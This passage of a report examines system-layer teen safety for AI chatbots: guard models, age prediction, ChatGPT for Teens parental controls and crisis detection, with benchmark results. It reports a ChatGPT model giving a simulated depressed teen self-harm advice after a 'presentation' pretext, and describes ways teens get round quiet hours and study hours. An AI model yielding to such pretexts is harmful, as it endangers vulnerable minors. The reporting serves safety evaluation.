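Blocking the diet plan keeps it from the girl but gives her no reason not to look for it elsewhere. In *CR4T*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are also a safety risk for teenagers, since they can end a conversation in which someone was asking for help. Their system therefore rewrites both unsafe replies and bare refusals, and leaves other replies unchanged.

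A small classifier first assigns the question to one of five areas, such as self-harm and emotional distress or substance use. The chatbot's model then writes its reply. If a detector flags the reply as unsafe or as a refusal, the system rewrites it using that area's rules on what to remove and what guidance to add. This works with any model because it uses only the model's text. In the team's experiments, it substantially reduced both unsafe replies and refusals, and it kept conversations more supportive and informative than rewriting every reply did.

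The classifier that picks the area was right about 85% of the time, so roughly one question in seven would get the wrong set of rules if its reply needed rewriting. Eating disorders are not one of the five areas, so the diet request would have to go under emotional distress or risky behaviour, and the advice the girl received would depend on which one the classifier picked. An operator who noticed this gap could add a sixth area.

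### Guard models that apply a written policy

An ordinary classifier infers a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so an operator who changes the rule has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight guard models that avoid this. The operator supplies a written policy along with the text to check, and the guard model produces a verdict and its reasoning. The operator can then change the rule by editing the policy, which takes "hours, not weeks" according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

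Writing a good policy is hard, and in March 2026 OpenAI released six on teen safety. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists their subjects: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. The diet request falls under harmful body ideals and behaviours. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they do not reflect the full extent of its internal ones. They do not cover emotional reliance, which California's law does, but everyone.ai, which advised on the policies, has written a separate one on overreliance.

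OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* sets out how to use them. For the diet request, the operator's system would send the body-ideals policy and the chatbot's draft reply to the guard model, which returns one of the labels defined in the policy. The operator decides what each label leads to, such as blocking the reply or queuing it for human review. If the operator then finds that the guard model also flags advice to swimmers about eating enough, it can add an exception for sports nutrition and test the revised policy on the pack's labelled examples. If the guard model now passes the sports advice and still catches the crash diets, the operator can release the change the same day. This example illustrates the speed and separate testing that supporters of the system layer have in mind.

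Guard models vary widely in how well they apply a policy they weren't trained on. YouthSafe gave existing guard models a description of youth risks in place of their usual categories. Without any further training, Aegis went from catching 45% of risky exchanges to 66%, with hardly any loss of precision, but Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 8%. OpenAI's own test required a model to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. Accuracy on any single policy must be at least that high, since one wrong label counted as a failure. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than a guard model working from the policy alone.

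Running guard models on everything is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for this sort of checking. For self-harm and biology, it first runs a small, fast classifier that errs toward flagging too much. Its internal guard model, Safety Reasoner, then reviews the flagged content.

This arrangement can remove most false alarms while the guard model reviews only a small share of messages. The self-harm classifier in the earlier example flagged 900 of a million messages correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Suppose a guard model reviews only those 10,890 messages, about 1% of the total, and keeps 95% of the correct flags while clearing 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 855 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so the share of correct flags rises from about 8% to 46%. The guard model can't recover the 100 dangerous messages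 that the classifier missed, so the first stage has to flag so many messages to keep that number low.

### Sending the conversation somewhere else

The product can have another model write the reply instead of correcting the first model's. A classifier flags the diet request, and the product sends the girl's conversation, with the teen prompt still at the top, to a model that has done better on questions about eating. The operator pays for the more careful model only for flagged conversations. Everyone else keeps the usual model, which avoids the risk of spillover that comes with retraining.

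The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. On KORA's benchmark, the gap between the best and worst OpenAI models was 53 points, about twice the average gain from stating the child's age. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's.

But operators can't easily tell in advance which model is safer. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on KORA, and in MinorBench the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, refused less often than most of the other models under every prompt that gave them a tutoring role. An operator that routes a worried teenager to the newest or slowest model, assuming it is safer, could make things worse. These benchmarks also test models in separate conversations. A model that takes over halfway inherits the history, including the first model's mistakes, and the benchmarks don't measure how well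 it recovers.

The product can also bypass the model and show a fixed response. This is sensible when the right words are known and any variation is a risk, but someone has to keep the text up to date. In a test of finished apps, KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* found that Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line disconnected since 2023. Whether the number came from the model or a template, the app could have prevented the mistake by replacing phone numbers with entries from a list that someone checks.

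### When a filter makes up for a weaker model

In its August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI used a safeguard outside the model in place of one within it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that update, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 at avoiding disallowed sexual content in difficult conversations drawn from real use, compared with 0.970 for the model it replaced. The failure rate therefore rose from 3.0% to 8.6%. OpenAI released the model anyway and added what it describes as a system-level mitigation to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

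This was a reasonable use of the system layer, and it shows that OpenAI, the company best placed to retrain the model, did not think it had to do so before release. We don't know whether the mitigation fully made up for the model's higher failure rate, because OpenAI runs these tests without the system-level safeguards. The mitigation would have to stop about two-thirds of the bad replies to return to the old failure rate on conversations like these, and OpenAI has not published what share it stops.

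Also, the test that showed the decline was for users in general. On OpenAI's separate test of its standards for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.971 for sexual content and its predecessor scored 0.962, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's teen protections also depend partly on extra safety training, so the case does not show that a filter alone protects children.

The same test gives a better idea of how the two layers might combine for the diet request. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders, the lowest of its six under-18 results, so it broke the teen standards in about 19% of very hard cases. If an output filter caught nine in ten of those replies, fewer than 2% would get through. The calculation is simply

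P(harmful reply shown) = P(model writes it) × P(filter misses it, given that the model wrote it).

The debate should focus on the second factor. A filter that catches nine in ten harmful replies overall may do much worse on those a well-trained model still produces, because they will tend to be subtle. If the filter missed half of them, nearly 10% would reach the teenager. Layers add the most protection when they fail on different things, but a guard model built from the same base as the chatbot, or trained on the same kind of data, seems more likely to fail on the same things as the chatbot.

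Tests of finished products suggest that this overlap is a problem in practice. KORA tested 11 popular apps in their default state, with all their prompts and filters working, as a 10-year-old or a 15-year-old might use them. It rated 47% of the 1,144 conversations as failures. Most apps handled explicit dangers such as sexual abuse and hate speech, but did worse on manipulation and emotional attachment. The apps looked safer from their settings and policies than they did in the conversations, so a list of safeguards can make a product seem safer than it is.

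ChatGPT's teen version shows a similar split. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*, it is supposed to handle subjects such as extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting more cautiously, but this isn't guaranteed in every reply. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some became worse in the new version. The institute, part of the children's media non-profit Common Sense Media, rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

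Some of these failures seem to come from badly built products rather than from a limit of the system layer. Ten of KORA's 11 apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child. A classifier that recognises addresses is not difficult to build, and developers can add one without retraining the chatbot. Bad construction is a less convincing explanation for the seven apps that coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. To catch that, a filter has to use the whole conversation to infer who the man is and what the child wants, because each message may look innocent on its own.

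### Building on a rented model

A business that rents its model often has to work at the system layer, even if that isn't the best place to make changes, so it needs to know how much it can do there. It can write prompts, change suppliers, and download gpt-oss-safeguard and the teen policies, which OpenAI licenses for commercial use and modification. It therefore doesn't need a large staff to have a decent guard model.

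Some small companies already work this way. In *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer*, Herlin describes how Pebble changed model suppliers after seeing its KORA results, then revised its system prompt and reran the benchmark to check the changes. Another company, MyDD.ai, scored 88.3% overall after investing heavily in safety. It scored above 95% on sexual content, online safety and bias but only 61.9% on developmental risk, which includes giving a child answers instead of helping them think and using vocabulary too advanced for their age. Content filters don't look for these problems, because no single reply is objectionable. A better prompt might help, but Herlin gives no before-and-after figures for either company, and both are success stories that KORA's own team chose to publish.

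This kind of testing would be a sensible part of California's risk assessment, although KORA doesn't certify compliance with any law. KORA covers only conversations of a limited length with a simulated child, so the business would have to test its age routing and parental controls separately.

Some operators don't use the tools available to them. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that many companion chatbot services did not check their outputs for child sexual exploitation material, which is one of the most basic filters. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, reported having no dedicated trust and safety staff. Large companies have gaps too. Google lets parents turn off its Gemini chatbot, but as of July 2026 they could not turn off the AI answers in Google Search, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Common Sense Media found that those answers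 included instructions for making deepfakes that a child could use for bullying.

Apps built for school did best in KORA's product tests. The sample was small, but the result fits MinorBench, where telling a maths tutor to ignore everything but maths worked better than telling it to be safe. When a chatbot has one job, the operator can write a short rule for what it should refuse, and users lose little if it refuses a question about food. A general assistant has to help the swimmer but stop the dieter, so its operator has to rely on classifiers and a model that can tell them apart.

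## Age checks, parental controls and usage limits

Age checks, parental settings and time limits are the child-safety measures that belong most clearly to the system layer. Most of them act on the account, so they would keep working if the operator switched to a different model. For example, if a parent blocks ChatGPT after ten at night, the block applies whatever the child asks and however the model would answer.

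Parental controls and usage limits protect a teenager only while she uses the account they apply to, and an operator can apply teen settings only to accounts it recognises as a teenager's.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the product unacceptable and describes it as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features". ChatGPT turns these on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. A few affect the replies. Study mode, for example, gives hints and questions instead of answers. Most of the others control when teenagers can use ChatGPT and which features are available.

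### Ways of establishing a user's age

A date-of-birth question is easy to add, but it only stops children who tell the truth. Common Sense Media's testers signed up for ChatGPT with ages from 13 to 19 and were never asked for a document or a selfie.

A device or app-store age signal depends on the birth date entered by whoever set up the device. The operating system stores an age range and passes it to each app, so the chatbot's operator doesn't have to handle identity documents. California's Adam's Law relies chiefly on this method. The signal is only as accurate as the birth date, and it could easily be wrong on a tablet that a whole family shares.

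Identity documents are harder to fake. The user uploads a passport or driving licence, and software reads the birth date and compares the photo with a live selfie. Face estimation uses the selfie alone to estimate an age. It doesn't need a name, but it is bound to struggle near the cutoff, since people just under and just over 18 look much the same. ChatGPT uses these two methods mainly to let adults out of the teen version. It sends these users to an outside company, Persona, which asks for a selfie, a document or both, depending on the country.

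Age prediction estimates a user's age from behaviour and account details. ChatGPT's system considers how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, usage patterns over time and the age the user stated, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European online-safety organisations, also lists language and device settings.

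Each of these signals is weak evidence of age by itself. An account used on weekday evenings to ask about quadratic equations could belong to a fifteen-year-old or a maths teacher. OpenAI updates its estimate over time, so an account can move to the teen version long after sign-up. The company also applies the teen version when it is in doubt, including when it has incomplete information about an account.

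Age prediction matters more for ChatGPT than for many other products. J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, pointed out that most platforms could also rely on an app-store gate, a card check or device-level parental controls. ChatGPT had none of these, so prediction would be its first safeguard. California's device age signal should change that for many users from 2027.

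### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors, and its system scores each account on how likely the user is to be a minor. A strict threshold, which moves accounts into the teen version on fairly weak evidence, correctly identifies 95 of the minors but also misplaces 90 adults. A looser threshold, which requires stronger evidence, identifies 80 minors and misplaces 18 adults.

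| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors in the teen version | 95 | 80 |
| Minors left in the adult version | 5 | 20 |
| Adults in the teen version | 90 | 18 |
| Share of teen-version accounts that belong to minors | 51% | 82% |

The strict threshold protects 15 more minors than the looser one but misplaces 72 more adults, or nearly five for each minor. It is better if missing a minor is at least five times as bad as misplacing an adult. That seems likely when the adult can fix the mistake with a selfie and a missed thirteen-year-old might use the adult version for years. It is less clear if many adults refuse to take the selfie.

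OpenAI's announcement of its age prediction system gave no error rates, and the only public figure is secondhand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the system at times mistook roughly 12% of minors for adults. The same report put ChatGPT's underage users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate could affect as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users in total at the April briefing, which would make roughly one in nine a minor, close to the one in ten in the example.

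The 12% figure is of limited use without the matching error rate for adults, because a system could catch every minor by treating everyone as a minor. It is also unclear whether the figure covered all minors or only those who hadn't given their real age. Some adults were placed in the teen version when the system rolled out, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported their complaints, but nobody has published how many adults were affected. When eight states sued OpenAI in October, it responded that no system is perfect, according to Stanciuc. That is fair, but outsiders can't judge how accurate this one is without both error rates.

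In a small test by Common Sense Media, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and also stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never moved an account into the teen version or asked for proof.

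A handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate, and the system might have caught these after a month. But if the accounts were new, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of applying the teen version when it has incomplete information. Perhaps the system relied heavily on the stated age of 19, or OpenAI means something narrower by "incomplete".

The test also found the same gap as *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, which reported that chatbots recognised a child's age but the products did nothing about it. OpenAI could add a rule that triggers an age check when a user plainly says they are under 18. This would cause some false alarms, for instance when a mother types a question for her son, but it wouldn't require changing the model.

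### ChatGPT for Teens, control by control

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and teenager must link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. The parent can then manage settings that the teenager can't override, and receives alerts in some serious situations, but can't read any conversations. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen version and can set their own quiet hours and study hours.

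Either the parent or the teenager can end the link between their accounts at any time. If the teenager ends it, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the teenager's account. The link also ends if ChatGPT classifies the teenager as 18 or older, and OpenAI's instructions allow for this happening too soon. A wrong age estimate could therefore remove both the parental controls and the teen version, although the parent would be notified.

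A linked parent can manage eleven ChatGPT settings, of which only "Reduce sensitive content" is set to its more protective option by default. It adds safeguards against graphic material, viral challenges, romantic or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. A teenager can't turn it off, but a linked parent may be able to. Voice, image generation, health data connections, web access for ChatGPT's agent and the use of conversations to train OpenAI's models are all on by default. Memory is also on by default, except in some regions. Quiet hours, study hours and the setting that starts new chats in Study mode are off by default.

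The table lists the controls that bear most directly on how a teenager uses ChatGPT, with the main weakness of each.

| Control | Default | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | Off | A teenager can change the device's time zone |
| Study hours | Off | A teenager can delete the "@study" tag |
| Memory | On in most regions | Turning it off doesn't limit the current chat |
| Break reminders | On | They seem to depend on the length of a single chat |
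| Image-upload reminders | On | They appear only before some uploads and don't block them |

**Quiet hours** are the strictest of these controls because they make ChatGPT unavailable at times a parent chooses. Common Sense Media's testers found no way around them within the app, but could get back in by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI could prevent this by tying the schedule to the parent's time zone instead of the device's clock.

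**Study hours** are much weaker. During them, ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of each message, but a student can delete the tag and get ordinary ChatGPT. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Even with the tag, it often offered a button labelled "Show me the answer". OpenAI's help page accurately describes study hours as a setting for how new chats start, but a parent could easily expect more from the name.

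**Memory** lets ChatGPT use facts it has saved from earlier conversations. A parent can turn it off to prevent a long-running chatbot friendship from building up across chats through those saved facts. Turning it off doesn't help within a single long conversation, because the earlier messages are still in the model's input. From 2027, California will require memory to be off by default for most children, so OpenAI will have to change its default there.

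Letting users delete memories can also be a problem. One tester, on an account registered to a 13-year-old, described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. An operator could store safety information where the user can't delete it, but would then hold a record of a teenager's mental health against the teenager's wishes.

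ChatGPT's **break reminders** rarely appeared in Common Sense Media's tests. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages that lasted about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of each chat rather than a teenager's total time on ChatGPT. If so, a teenager who often starts new chats could pass the three-hour mark in California's SB 243 without a reminder. An account-wide timer would be a simple fix.

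**Image-upload reminders** prompt teenagers to check a picture for private information before they share it. OpenAI gives the example of a photo of handwritten maths notes. Common Sense Media's testers couldn't trigger a warning by entering personal data into teen accounts, possibly because the feature doesn't cover text.

None of this seems to vary with age within the teen version. The testers compared accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found no difference in the language, subjects or complexity of the replies. Each account already includes a date of birth, so OpenAI could set different defaults for younger teenagers without a new age check.

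### Google and Meta

Google has more information than OpenAI for estimating a user's age. J reported in September 2025 that Google was testing a system in the United States that estimates age from search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account, and applies stricter protections to likely minors. Years of searches may well give a better estimate than a few weeks of chats, but they also reveal more about the person.

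Meta also uses age prediction, and it introduced parent alerts about self-harm conversations with Meta AI before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with Study Hours*. A New Mexico court ordered Meta in August to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), so Meta's settings may soon change.

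Determining which company's system works best would require error rates measured on comparable groups of users, rather than a list of settings, and the companies haven't published those rates.

### Do families use the controls, and do they work?

The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, tested ChatGPT's parental controls in November 2025 with a simulated teen account. Zhu reported problems with age assurance, delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and in-chat purchases in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) quotes the testers' conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content".

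FOSI tested an earlier product. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* lists quiet hours, voice, memory, image generation and model training as the settings parents could change at the time. OpenAI added age prediction two months after the test and launched ChatGPT for Teens seven months after that, so FOSI's results can't show how often the current safeguards fail. But two of its complaints still apply to the design. Linking accounts is still optional, and OpenAI still warns that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations, so a teenager could continue an old chat under the old settings.

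Both organisations that tested these controls have ties to OpenAI. The company has since joined the Family Online Safety Institute, and Common Sense Media advised it on the original parental controls, according to Consumer Reports. Both organisations published harsh results, which the ties do not seem to have softened.

The number of families using the controls is unknown. According to Better Internet for Kids, OpenAI described engagement from families as good at the April briefing but gave no number. When the product launched, Torney and Radesky listed the number of linked accounts among their unanswered questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

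Experience with other products suggests that many parents don't use chatbot parental controls. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls* cites a FOSI survey in which almost half of parents weren't using the parental controls available on various kinds of digital media. Firstpost's *Worried about what your kids are using ChatGPT for?* quotes Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, as saying that "the vast majority of parents don't use them".

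These two claims may both be true. A parent who has set a limit on one games console can be counted in a survey as a user of parental controls, even if very few parents have changed the settings of any particular app. ChatGPT's controls also take more effort to set up than a console's, because the parent needs an account and the teenager has to agree to the link. Krieger concluded that parental controls do little unless the defaults are restrictive. In most regions, ten of ChatGPT's eleven settings are not restrictive by default.

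Even less is known about whether reminders and time limits change how much teenagers use chatbots. Common Sense Media noted that OpenAI had published no safety data on individual features that outsiders could use to check its claims. The closest evidence comes from a test in which testers asked ChatGPT to do a homework assignment with Study mode off. A reminder suggesting Study mode appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. The reminder therefore doesn't stop students who ignore it. The test can't show how many real students would accept the suggestion, because the testers were trying to get the assignment done.

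A hard limit such as quiet hours will, if it works, reduce use of the account it applies to, but the teenager may find other ways to chat. Consumer Reports noted that a child could open a new account with a different email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. They could also use another chatbot. OpenAI could learn a lot by giving break reminders to a random half of teen accounts and comparing total daily use between the two groups, although this would miss use that moved to other products.

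### Privacy, access and protections for everyone

Age checks also affect adults, because an operator can't find the minors among its users without checking everyone. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) says that identity documents and face scans are more reliable than a user's word, but warns that they give companies a lot of sensitive data. It describes the risk as greatest at smaller companies, which attract less scrutiny than OpenAI and might be tempted to use the data for advertising. It also cites the European Data Protection Board's view that age assurance "must be the least intrusive possible".

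OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to check users' selfies or identity documents. Persona deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. This reduces the privacy risk, but users still have to trust Persona, and a small operator might choose a less careful supplier.

Age prediction doesn't require documents, but it relies on monitoring what people do. According to J, this comes close to surveillance, but collecting fewer behavioural signals can make the estimate less accurate and leave more young teenagers in the adult version. Adults who don't want OpenAI to estimate their age can object by email or, if their account is eligible, verify their age with Persona, which stops the estimation but subjects them to another form of scrutiny.

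J thinks companies are too quick to treat safety and privacy as opposites, and suggests several techniques that could improve both. A cryptographic proof could let a phone confirm that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date. A program that estimates age from a selfie could run on the phone itself, so that the image never leaves it. Both would limit what the chatbot company learns, but the cryptographic proof would still require someone to have checked the owner's age.

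Verification can also make teenagers harder to detect, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. If a sixteen-year-old persuaded an older brother to take the selfie and Persona accepted it, OpenAI would no longer check the account for signs of a teenage user.

Age checks may also wrongly restrict adults who have no identity document or don't want to show one, since a face estimate can misjudge their age. OpenAI can reply that these adults keep their accounts and can still use ChatGPT to study, create and ask questions. A mistake is therefore much less serious than a ban would be, but an adult novelist who wants help with a violent scene would still have reason to complain.

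An operator can avoid many of these problems by changing who gets the teen version. Common Sense Media recommends treating every user as underage until they prove otherwise. It would also keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until OpenAI fixes the problems Common Sense Media found. Or the operator could give everyone the child protections, as Adam's Law allows, and not check ages. The table applies these policies to the same 1,000 accounts, assuming that age checks make no mistakes.

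| Policy | Minors in the adult version | Adults who start in the teen version | Adults who must prove their age to leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prediction | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Strict prediction | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Teen version until the user proves their age | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Teen version for everyone | 0 | 900 | Nobody can leave |

Giving every user the child protections is the best option for privacy and removes any reason to lie about one's age. It would suit a homework app, whose adult users would lose little, but adults using a general assistant would lose much more. California's default limit of two hours a day would make no sense for an accountant who uses ChatGPT at work, and she has no parent to change the setting.

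A general-purpose assistant could give everyone the protections that adults would hardly notice, such as break reminders, warnings before photo uploads and memory that stays off until the user turns it on. It would then need age checks only for stricter measures. Errors in those checks would also do less harm, because a teenager misclassified as an adult would keep the protections that everyone gets.

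OpenAI planned an adult mode with erotic chats, which would make it more serious when an age check mistakes a teenager for an adult. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to find ways to access it. In March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said adult mode was still coming.

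## Crisis detection, helpline referral and alerts to parents

Helping a suicidal teenager is harder than enforcing quiet hours or time limits, because the product has to recognise what she has said and respond in time. California and New York require operators to have a procedure for this, and most of the steps can run outside the model that writes the replies.

### From a message to an alert

Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that her family would be better off without her. A classifier, separate from the model that talks to her, scores her message for signs of suicidal intent. But if the model asks her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, her answer will probably be easier to classify than her first remark.

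The product then has to judge how urgent the danger is. Clinicians do this by asking about intent, access to means, recent injuries and who is available to help. A classifier can estimate urgency from what the girl has already typed, but it can't ask her anything, so this step partly depends on the model.

When the product detects signs of a crisis, it should change the reply by adding an instruction to the model's input, showing a fixed message or handing the conversation to another model. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT in October 2025 sent distressed users' conversations to either a reasoning model or GPT-5 Instant, depending on which model the user had selected. A fixed message doesn't depend on a model, but it can't respond to what the child says next. The interface can also show a helpline beside the reply, as Claude's website does.

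When OpenAI's systems flag a possible self-harm crisis on a teen account with a linked parent, trained reviewers look at it before any alert goes out, according to OpenAI's help page. If they find a serious concern, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification that includes the type of concern but nothing the teenager wrote. In rare emergencies, OpenAI may involve the police if it can't reach a parent, according to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025).

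| Step | What can perform it | Does it need the model in the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect possible suicidal intent | A classifier | No, but the model's questions can bring out clearer evidence |
| Judge the urgency | A classifier, then a person | Partly, because the model can ask the user questions |
| Change the reply | The same model, another model or a fixed message | Only if the same model keeps replying |
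| Show a helpline | The interface | No |
| Review the conversation | Trained staff | No |
| Alert a parent or emergency service | Staff and a notification system | No |

### How chatbots respond to simulated teenagers in crisis

Researchers can't ethically test chatbots on suicidal teenagers, so they pose as teenagers or have another model do so. Education Week (2025) reported on an early test in which ChatGPT recommended crisis lines but also gave harmful advice once the researchers said the information was for a presentation. Within two minutes, it was explaining to a simulated teenager with depression how to self-harm "safely". Referral to a helpline offers little protection if the same conversation contains such advice.

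Chatbots then got better at handling the obvious cases. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave fully acceptable replies in 91% after an October 2025 update, up from 77% before it (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to further training. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had also improved on explicit suicide content but still missed signs of other mental health conditions common among young people.

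*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot models. Each conversation lasted up to 20 exchanges. In about half the conversations, the chatbot had a system prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17 and instructing it to put safety first and direct teenagers in immediate danger to crisis support. Another model graded the replies against 22 criteria.

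The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But the failure rate stayed at 52% when a teenager only hinted at suicide, and close to 75% for responding to self-harm. The prompt apparently worked better at telling the model what to avoid than at helping it notice danger. The model can reduce romantic replies just by following an instruction, but to respond to a girl who says her family would be better off without her, it has to understand what she means.

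These rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because a model failed a criterion if it failed in any of the roughly nine versions of a scenario. The grading model's ratings of reply quality also matched clinicians' ratings only moderately. The team tested the models without the apps around them, so the results can't show whether a separate classifier would have caught the hints.

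Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the models wrote before replying. When the reasoning did not identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan every required action, 58% failed. When it planned every required action, 14% failed. Some of this difference may arise because the risks that models identify are easier to handle. Still, it suggests a system-level measure that was not part of the general teen prompt. When a classifier detects a possible crisis, the product could insert a short checklist telling the model to ask whether the user is safe, find out who is nearby and offer a helpline.

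Such a checklist would also need to say what to do when a teenager refuses help. In 6% of cases, the model identified the risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a required step, almost always because the teenager had already said no. Of those replies, 68% failed. A sensible rule might be to stop repeating the refused suggestion but keep checking on the teenager's safety.

### Showing a helpline and getting someone to use it

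ChatGPT became less likely to name a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, although showing one should be the easiest step to make reliable. Common Sense Media ran the same prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch, including 201 that child psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. The table shows how often replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of help.

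| Kind of help in the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A suggestion to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Some of these prompts have a better answer than a hotline. A girl who faints after skipping meals may need a doctor more than a counsellor on the phone, so the 74% figure is probably a fairer measure than the 23%. Even so, about one reply in four included none of the resources the psychiatrists wanted. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, where the case for one is strongest, and from 63% to 3% for depression.

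The launch may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September. Whatever the cause, an operator could fix much of it without retraining by using a classifier to decide when to show the helpline. The classifier would have to be selective, because ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them. A teenager who sees a hotline notice whenever she asks about concentrating in class may stop reading it before she needs it.

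Questions also became much rarer in the replies. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained one, usually to check whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13% did. When one tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, ChatGPT's reply did not include a question about where the friend was. Fewer questions also mean less evidence for any later classifier or human reviewer.

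Some of the failures came from the interface rather than the model. One tester was describing days without sleep and hearing voices when ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies they preferred. Another was an hour into a conversation about disordered eating when it asked them to rate the app. Adding a crisis flag that turns off such requests would be a small change to the interface.

Tests with pretend teenagers can't show whether a real teenager would call the helpline. California's annual reports won't show this either, because the law requires operators to count referrals, not calls. An operator could at least record how many users tap the number, and a helpline could ask callers how they found it.

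OpenAI has published a similar figure for break reminders. Nearly half of the teenagers who saw one paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have done so anyway. Withholding a helpline number from some users to create such a group would be wrong, but an operator could compare two wordings of the referral or two positions on the screen.

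### Why most flags are false alarms

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that the estimate might change substantially as its methods improved. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.5 million people a week.

Take a million users and suppose that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk. A detector with the same error rates as the earlier self-harm classifier, which caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, would flag 1,350 users correctly and 9,985 wrongly. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is therefore

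1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

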